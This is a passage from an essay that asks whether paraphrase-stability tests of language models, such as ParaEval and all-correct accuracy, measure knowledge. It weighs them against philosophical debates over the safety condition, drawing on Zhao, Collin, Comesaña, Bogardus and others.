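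The method removed less of the gap between English and Spanish for four large published models, only 14 to 32% on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Those models were not trained on matched text, so some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge.

Training models on the same documents also doesn't guarantee that they learn the same amount. The best evidence that the matched models did comes from a version of the easy science test in which they wrote their own answers, where the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish one 33.2%. But on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, gaps of 2 to 7 points remained even after Janeiro and colleagues accepted more forms of each answer.

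ParaEval also guards against lucky guesses, which any-correct accuracy does not, by rewording the wrong options as well as the correct one. When Janeiro and colleagues reworded only the correct option, the smallest English model's MMLU score rose from 33.3% to 62.5%. Chance alone could produce a rise of that size. If a model scored every wording at random, a correct option with six wordings would beat three wrong options with one wording each in six cases out of nine, or 67%. If every option had six wordings, random scoring would pick the correct one 25% of the time, the same as guessing among four options.

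The result can therefore be lower than the original score, as it was on HellaSwag, whereas any-correct accuracy can't fall below headline accuracy if the original wording is included. On one question about speed, the model first correctly chose "They slow down". The best wordings of the right and wrong answers were "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", and the model gave the wrong one a slightly higher probability. The original success seems to have depended partly on the phrasing.

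An answer can succeed convincingly under ParaEval and still not be safe. In a question about ecological relationships, the correct option was "parasite-host". The smallest English model gave it a probability of about 1.5% and gave "mutualism" 2.7%, so it got the question wrong. It gave the paraphrase "parasitism" 61%. The model had probably learned the connection, and ParaEval correctly detected it. But the model answered incorrectly under the benchmark's own wording, so its success with "parasitism" could easily have been an error.

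When Janeiro and colleagues averaged over the wordings, the gap between the English and Spanish models on the science questions grew to between 4 and 6 points. This isn't a fair test of stability, because they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, and a single awkward wording can sharply lower such an average.

The same data could provide a proper stability score. A tester could pick one wording of each option at random, record whether the correct option wins, and repeat this many times. The share of wins would be θ for that question. Six wordings for each of four options give 1,296 combinations, and the tester could score them all with the existing probabilities.

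### Stability as a test of belief

Agreement between wordings may instead be evidence that the model has a belief at all. A belief is about the world, so it shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent sentences expresses it. If someone accepted that Canberra is the capital of Australia but denied that Australia's capital is Canberra, we would doubt that they had any settled view on the matter. AI researchers have often set a lower bar for models, crediting them with knowing a fact once they correctly complete a single sentence such as "The capital of Germany is".

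On this reading, a model that answers Canberra to one wording of a question and Sydney to another has no belief about the answer. It therefore has no true belief that could easily have been false, and the safety condition doesn't apply. Some philosophers also hold that knowledge is just true belief. If they are right, a tester only needs to establish that the model has a belief and that the belief is true.

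The two readings treat some patterns of answers differently:

| Answers to five wordings | As a test of belief | As a test of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra five times | A true belief | No errors found |
| Canberra four times, Sydney once | Probably a true belief, with one slip | An error in a nearby case |
| Canberra three times, declined twice | Weaker evidence of a belief | No errors found |
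| Canberra twice, then Sydney, Perth and Melbourne | No settled belief | Errors in three nearby cases |
| Sydney five times | A false belief | No true belief to assess |

A test of belief should give credit for consistency even when the answer is wrong, so the natural metric is how often the model gives its most common answer. A test of safety instead starts from a correct answer and checks for wrong ones. Refusals cast doubt on whether the model has a belief, but they don't change its error-free accuracy.

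The belief reading works better for answers that change with almost every wording, since it is odd to describe the model in the fourth row as believing four different things in turn. It explains the second row less well, because four matching answers out of five are good evidence of a belief. The remaining question is whether that belief is secure enough to count as knowledge, which the safety condition is meant to answer.

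A tester could use both readings in order, first checking that one answer clearly dominates and then counting the remaining errors. The first check could use questions about what follows from the belief, so that the two steps don't rely on the same answers. For example, a model that believes Canberra is Australia's capital should also name Canberra when asked in which city foreign ambassadors to Australia usually work.

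## When do stability and knowledge come apart?

A model can answer every wording of a question correctly and still be right by luck, because rewording changes neither the facts nor the text the model learned from. A model may also know an answer that it sometimes gets wrong, if the errors come from misreading the question or using a less reliable method. Some philosophers argue that knowledge doesn't require safety, so someone can know something even if they could easily have been wrong about it.

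### An outdated answer that became true again

Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 until September 2022. Imagine a model trained only on text from before 2019, and another that searches the web before it answers. Suppose a tester asks each of them for the name in ten wordings, on three different dates:

| Date | Correct name | Older model | Model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
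| 2018 | Astana | Astana, 10 of 10 right | Astana, 10 of 10 right |
| 2021 | Nur-Sultan | Astana, 0 of 10 right | Nur-Sultan, 10 of 10 right |
| October 2022 | Astana | Astana, 10 of 10 right | Astana, 10 of 10 right |

In October 2022, both models have a perfect stability score. But the older model is right only by coincidence, since a few weeks earlier it would have given the same answer and been wrong every time. Asking for the capital in ten wordings tests whether a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes, but not whether it would change when the correct answer does.

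By 2026, the city has been called Astana again for four years, so the older model's answer may no longer be one that could easily have been false. But the model has not changed, and its answer is right only because Kazakhstan restored the name. It seems odd to say that the model now knows the name just because time has passed.

A tester could check for this problem by asking about other things that changed after 2018. If the model still names Elizabeth II as the British monarch, its information about Kazakhstan is probably out of date too.

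A similar problem arises when the source is unreliable. Suppose a model learned someone's birth year from a web page where half the dates are wrong, but this one happens to be right. If the page had given a different year, the model would probably have repeated that year however the question was worded. A stability score tests how consistently the model's answers reflect what it learned, but not whether the text it learned from is a reliable guide to the facts.

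### When the answer could not have been false

Unlike the name of a capital, which can change, the product of 12 and 13 could only ever have been 156. A belief that 12 × 13 = 156 is therefore automatically safe, even if it is a lucky guess, unless errors about neighbouring claims also count.

Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, discusses an example of Pritchard's that shows why they need to count. Mathema uses a calculator to work out 12 × 13 and gets 156. Unknown to Mathema, the calculator is broken and produces random answers, so Mathema's true belief isn't knowledge.

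The calculator could easily have shown 157, and Mathema would have believed it. A language model that worked the same way would probably give different answers to "12 × 13" and "thirteen dozen", so rewording the question would usually expose it.

A calculator that has jammed on 156 is harder to catch, because it shows the right answer however you enter 12 × 13. The fault only shows when you try a different calculation, such as 12 × 14. Whether that error counts depends on the version of safety. Pritchard counts all beliefs formed on the same basis, so if the basis is "using this calculator", every calculation matters. Zhao also describes a proposal by Jaakko Hirvelä that counts only claims on the subject the person is inquiring into. If that subject is just "What is 12 times 13?", errors about 12 × 14 don't count. Hirvelä also requires a method that tends to get such questions right, which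 would presumably rule out the jammed calculator.

The problem also arises outside mathematics. Schwarz points out in *Epistemic luck* that any true belief about something that could not easily have been different is automatically safe, but it can still be true by luck. Suppose a model wrongly places Canberra in the state of Victoria. It will answer no when asked whether Canberra is in New South Wales, however the question is worded. That answer is correct because Canberra is in a separate territory, but the model gives it for the wrong reason. Asking which state or territory Canberra is in would reveal the mistake.

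### Which related questions should a test include?

These examples suggest testing related questions as well as rewordings. Here is how five imaginary systems might do on 12 × 13 and on other sums with two-digit numbers:

| System | 12 × 13 in ten wordings | Other sums | Does it know that 12 × 13 = 156? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | No |
| Always answers 156 | All right | Nearly all wrong | No |
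| Learned a few products from a good textbook | All right | Mostly wrong | Plausibly |
| Multiplies correctly | All right | All right | Yes |
| Multiplies correctly, but has a fixed reply of 156 for 12 × 13 that nobody checked | All right | All right | Doubtful |

Testing other multiplication problems separates the system that always answers 156 from the one that multiplies. But it would be an unfair test of the system that learned the answer from a textbook, just as it would be for a child who has memorised some multiplication tables. That system should be tested on other products from the same textbook. The right set of related questions therefore depends on how the system gets its answer.

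An error on a related question can also be irrelevant. In an example Zhao takes from Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and the customer tells her it was a tie. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score. The customer could easily have given her a false score instead, yet she seems to know that the match was a tie. Similarly, a model could know the century in which a war took place while often getting the year wrong.

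Defenders of safety can reply that being told about a tie is a different basis from being told a score, or that the two claims aren't close enough. Zhao observes that it is unclear whether such debates can make progress without an agreed way to distinguish bases or measure closeness.

Piller's *Beware of Safety* gives a reason to include questions with different correct answers. Piller argues that we want to get the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and have no real interest in whether a particular belief would stay true in nearby cases. We want beliefs that fit the facts, just as we want shoes that fit our feet. A perturbation set can't test for the ability to get the right answer when that answer changes, but Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets come closer, because most of their edits change the correct answer.

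### Zhao's dilemma

Zhao argues that no existing rule about which neighbouring claims count gives the right result in both of the following cases.

Roger's friend Novak works for MI6, the British intelligence service. Novak believes that MI6 secretly keeps human brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. To hide this, he tells Roger that it doesn't, and Roger believes him. Novak is wrong about the brains, so his lie is true. Roger's belief is correct only because Novak's mistake and dishonesty cancel out, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

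But Roger's belief is hard to classify as unsafe. The technology to do this doesn't exist, so the belief could not easily have been false, and Novak is reliable on every other subject. The only likely error is about Novak, who would claim, if asked, to believe that there are no such brains, and would fool Roger. We can classify Roger's original belief as unsafe only if we count this error too.

In another example, Stella is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds. She prepares her lessons from reliable books and tells her students that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Most philosophers would say that the students now know this. But the school requires Stella to say that she believes everything she teaches, so the students too could easily form a false belief about what their teacher believes. If that kind of error makes a belief unsafe, the students don't know what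 Stella taught them, but if it doesn't, Roger's belief is safe.

The two cases seem different, because Stella's words come from good sources and Novak's come from a mistake. If that is what matters, asking more questions may not tell them apart, and we would have to examine where the information came from. The same would be true of a language model, which can repeat text from a bad source as fluently as text from a good one.

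### Possibilities we haven't ruled out

Collin (2018), in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths*, argues that counting neighbouring claims won't solve the problem. Suppose Joe believes everything he reads on a toy ball, which gives only statements that could not have been false, such as "Water is H₂O". Joe has no idea where the ball came from. Every belief he gets from it is true, as is every neighbouring belief he could easily have got from it, but he is still only lucky to be right.

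In another of Collin's cases, Joe gives a DNA sample to a machine that identifies people's parents. It works perfectly for everyone else, but someone has programmed it to tell Joe, without checking, that his parents are cousins. They happen to be cousins, so the answer is correct. Neither testing the machine on other people nor asking it again about Joe's parents would reveal the fault. The system in the table with a fixed reply for 12 × 13 has the same fault.

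Collin's solution uses *epistemic possibilities*, the ways the world might turn out to be that a person can't rule out by reasoning alone. For such a person, it is epistemically possible that water is made of something other than H₂O, even though on the usual view water could not have been anything else.

Collin decides which of these possibilities are close by starting with a partial description of the actual situation that covers only how the person formed the belief. A possibility that fills gaps in this description is close, while one that contradicts it is further away. The description of Joe with the toy ball includes the words he read but not what water is made of. A situation in which water is something else and the ball still shows "H₂O" only fills a gap, so it is close. Joe would be wrong in that situation, so his belief is unsafe.

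Someone who learned the same fact from a good textbook is in a better position, because the textbook reports what chemists found when they worked out what water is made of. If water were made of something else, the textbook would give that answer instead. Similarly, a working calculator would show the right answer to 12 × 13 whatever it was, while a broken one would not.

This explains the difference between good and bad sources better than counting neighbouring claims does, but it depends heavily on what the description includes. Collin also discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of Penelope, a game-show contestant who always picks the answer shown in purple. The producer also loves purple and always uses it for the correct answer. Collin says Penelope is merely lucky because the producer's habit is not part of the basis for her choice. But a textbook reader may know as little about the chemists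 as Penelope knows about the producer, so we need a reason to include the chemists' work in one description and leave the producer's habit out of the other.

A language model can give stable correct answers without knowing that they are correct. If the writers of a multiple-choice test tend to make the correct option the longest, a model that always picks the longest option will do well, even when a tester shuffles the options. To check whether a model is using this shortcut, the tester could lengthen the wrong options and see whether its accuracy falls.

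### Wrong answers without a false belief

Stable answers may not reflect knowledge. A model can also give a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with what it knows, so a fragile answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge.

Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might mishear "Australia" as "Austria" and answer "Vienna". The answer is wrong, but the person hasn't formed a false belief about Australia. A model could make the same mistake if the question contained a typo such as "Austrlia", and the item would then no longer count towards all-correct accuracy.

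Asking for complete sentences can reveal misreadings. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "The capital of Austria is Vienna," it has given a true answer to a different question. If it answers "The capital of Australia is Vienna," the statement is false. This check can miss some misreadings, because a model can misread a question and still copy the country's name correctly into its answer.

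The distinction between a wrong answer and a false belief also assumes that models can have beliefs, which is disputed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence that language models represent the world but consider the case for beliefs and desires inconclusive. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models have both beliefs and desires.

### Wrong answers on a different basis

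Rewording a question can also change how a model arrives at its answer. Suppose a model has a calculator. When a customer types "236 × 4,817", the model uses the calculator and correctly answers 1,136,812. When the customer instead asks how many tins are on 236 pallets of 4,817 tins each, the model multiplies without the calculator and gets the answer wrong.

Suppose the tester tries 20 wordings of this problem. The model uses the calculator for 12 and gets them all right. It does the other eight without the calculator and gets two right. Its success rate is 70% overall, but 100% with the calculator and 25% without it. If using the calculator counts as a separate basis for its answers, the answers the model got that way may well be safe, despite its six errors.

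This excuse is easy to abuse. Suppose a model correctly names Australia's capital in eight wordings out of ten but says "Sydney" in the two that begin with "Quick question". Someone could claim that answering quick questions is a separate basis, and so raise the model's score from eight out of ten to eight out of eight. They could excuse any error this way, which would make the test pointless.

Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, discusses a clock that works properly for only one minute a day. If you look at it during that minute, the basis for your belief about the time could be "looking at this clock" or "looking at this clock while it works". Grundmann chooses the first, because people normally intend to use a clock that works all day, not one that works only when they look. Similarly, someone who asks a model a question doesn't intend to use a method that fails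 when the question starts with "Quick question".

A basis can be defined by more than a person's intentions. Grundmann also considers normal external conditions and the purpose of a method. In *Is Safety in Danger?*, Broncano-Berrocal rejects several ways of distinguishing methods because they would prevent safety from explaining well-known cases, and proposes a rule that relies on facts outside the believer's mind.

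For language models, one reasonable way to separate bases is by how the model produced its answers, regardless of whether they were right. Suitable evidence includes records of calculator use and whether the model used long reasoning. The tester should choose the categories before seeing the grades and apply them to right and wrong answers alike. In the example above, the two sums the model got right without the calculator don't count as calculator successes.

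### Can someone know without being safe?

Even if the calculator is a separate basis, the customer could easily have phrased the problem in a way that didn't trigger it. In 2005, Juan Comesaña used a similar case to argue that knowledge doesn't require safety.

Andy is having a Halloween party and has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests that the party is down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees him, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells the guest to take the left road, and the party is there.

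Comesaña says the guest knows where the party is. But the guest could easily have dressed up as Michael, and then Judy would have given the same directions and the directions would have been wrong. So the guest's belief seems to be knowledge even though it is unsafe.

Bogardus replies that the belief is safe because the danger had passed by the time the guest formed it. Suppose poison gas is seeping into your house and you put on your gas mask just in time. You were in danger a moment ago, but now you are safe. Similarly, once the guest has decided against the costume, Judy's directions are no longer a threat.

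McBride gives a similar defence in *Safety* and adds a variation. If the guest had decided by tossing a coin, the right result would depend on luck, and we would be less willing to say that the guest knows. This distinction could matter for the model with the calculator. Its answer looks secure if it always uses the calculator for sums typed in figures and the customer has typed the sum that way, but the case is more like the coin toss if random sampling determines whether it uses the calculator.

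Bogardus rejects Comesaña's example but agrees with the conclusion, and offers a case in which the danger is still present. Smith has the world's most accurate clock in her office. A radioactive substance nearby could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith reads the clock at 8:22, while it is still working, and forms a true belief about the time. Bogardus says that she knows the time, even though she could easily have read the clock a little earlier or later and found it frozen at 8:22.

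One objection is that Smith's belief is safe but not *safely* safe. On this view, the clock was working when she looked, and the only danger was that it could easily have become unreliable. Bogardus replies that her belief is unsafe on the versions of safety held by Sosa, Pritchard and Hawthorne. He also appeals to the ordinary meaning of "safe", since you wouldn't call a chair a safe place to sit if the same substance could set off a bomb under it at any moment.

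Broncano-Berrocal argues that the example shows only that safety must apply to a particular method. Grundmann similarly allows a method to include external conditions. If Smith's method is "reading a clock that is working normally", cases in which the clock has frozen don't make her belief unsafe. But we need a reason to describe the method that way for Smith and not for the person who looks at the clock that works for one minute a day.

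Another possible response is to deny that Smith knows the time. Pritchard similarly denies that Ernie has knowledge if every bag nearly catches in the rubbish chute. Smith's clock is also working normally but very close to failing, so anyone who agrees with Pritchard about the chute has some reason to doubt that Smith knows.

If Bogardus is right, some knowledge is unsafe, and even a perfect measure of safety would wrongly exclude it. A user might still want that measure. Bogardus compares Smith's clock to a sturdy bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. The bridge may get you across, but you would want to know about the danger before choosing a route.

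### Can a safe belief still be lucky?

In *Safety and epistemic luck*, Hiller and Neta (2007) argue that safety doesn't properly express the idea that knowledge excludes luck. They propose an alternative in the same spirit and find that it fails too. Zhao counts them among the philosophers who argue that a belief can be lucky even though it is true in every nearby case.

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones strikes a dry match and expects it to light, as matches of that brand always have. It does light, but because of a rare burst of radiation instead of friction. In every nearby case, friction would have lit it, so the belief is true in all of them. But there is still something lucky about Jones being right this time.

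Defenders of safety who treat it as only one requirement for knowledge can accept such cases. Grundmann argues that no such case refutes the best version of safety. But if Hiller and Neta are right, an answer could pass a perfect test of safety and still be true by luck.
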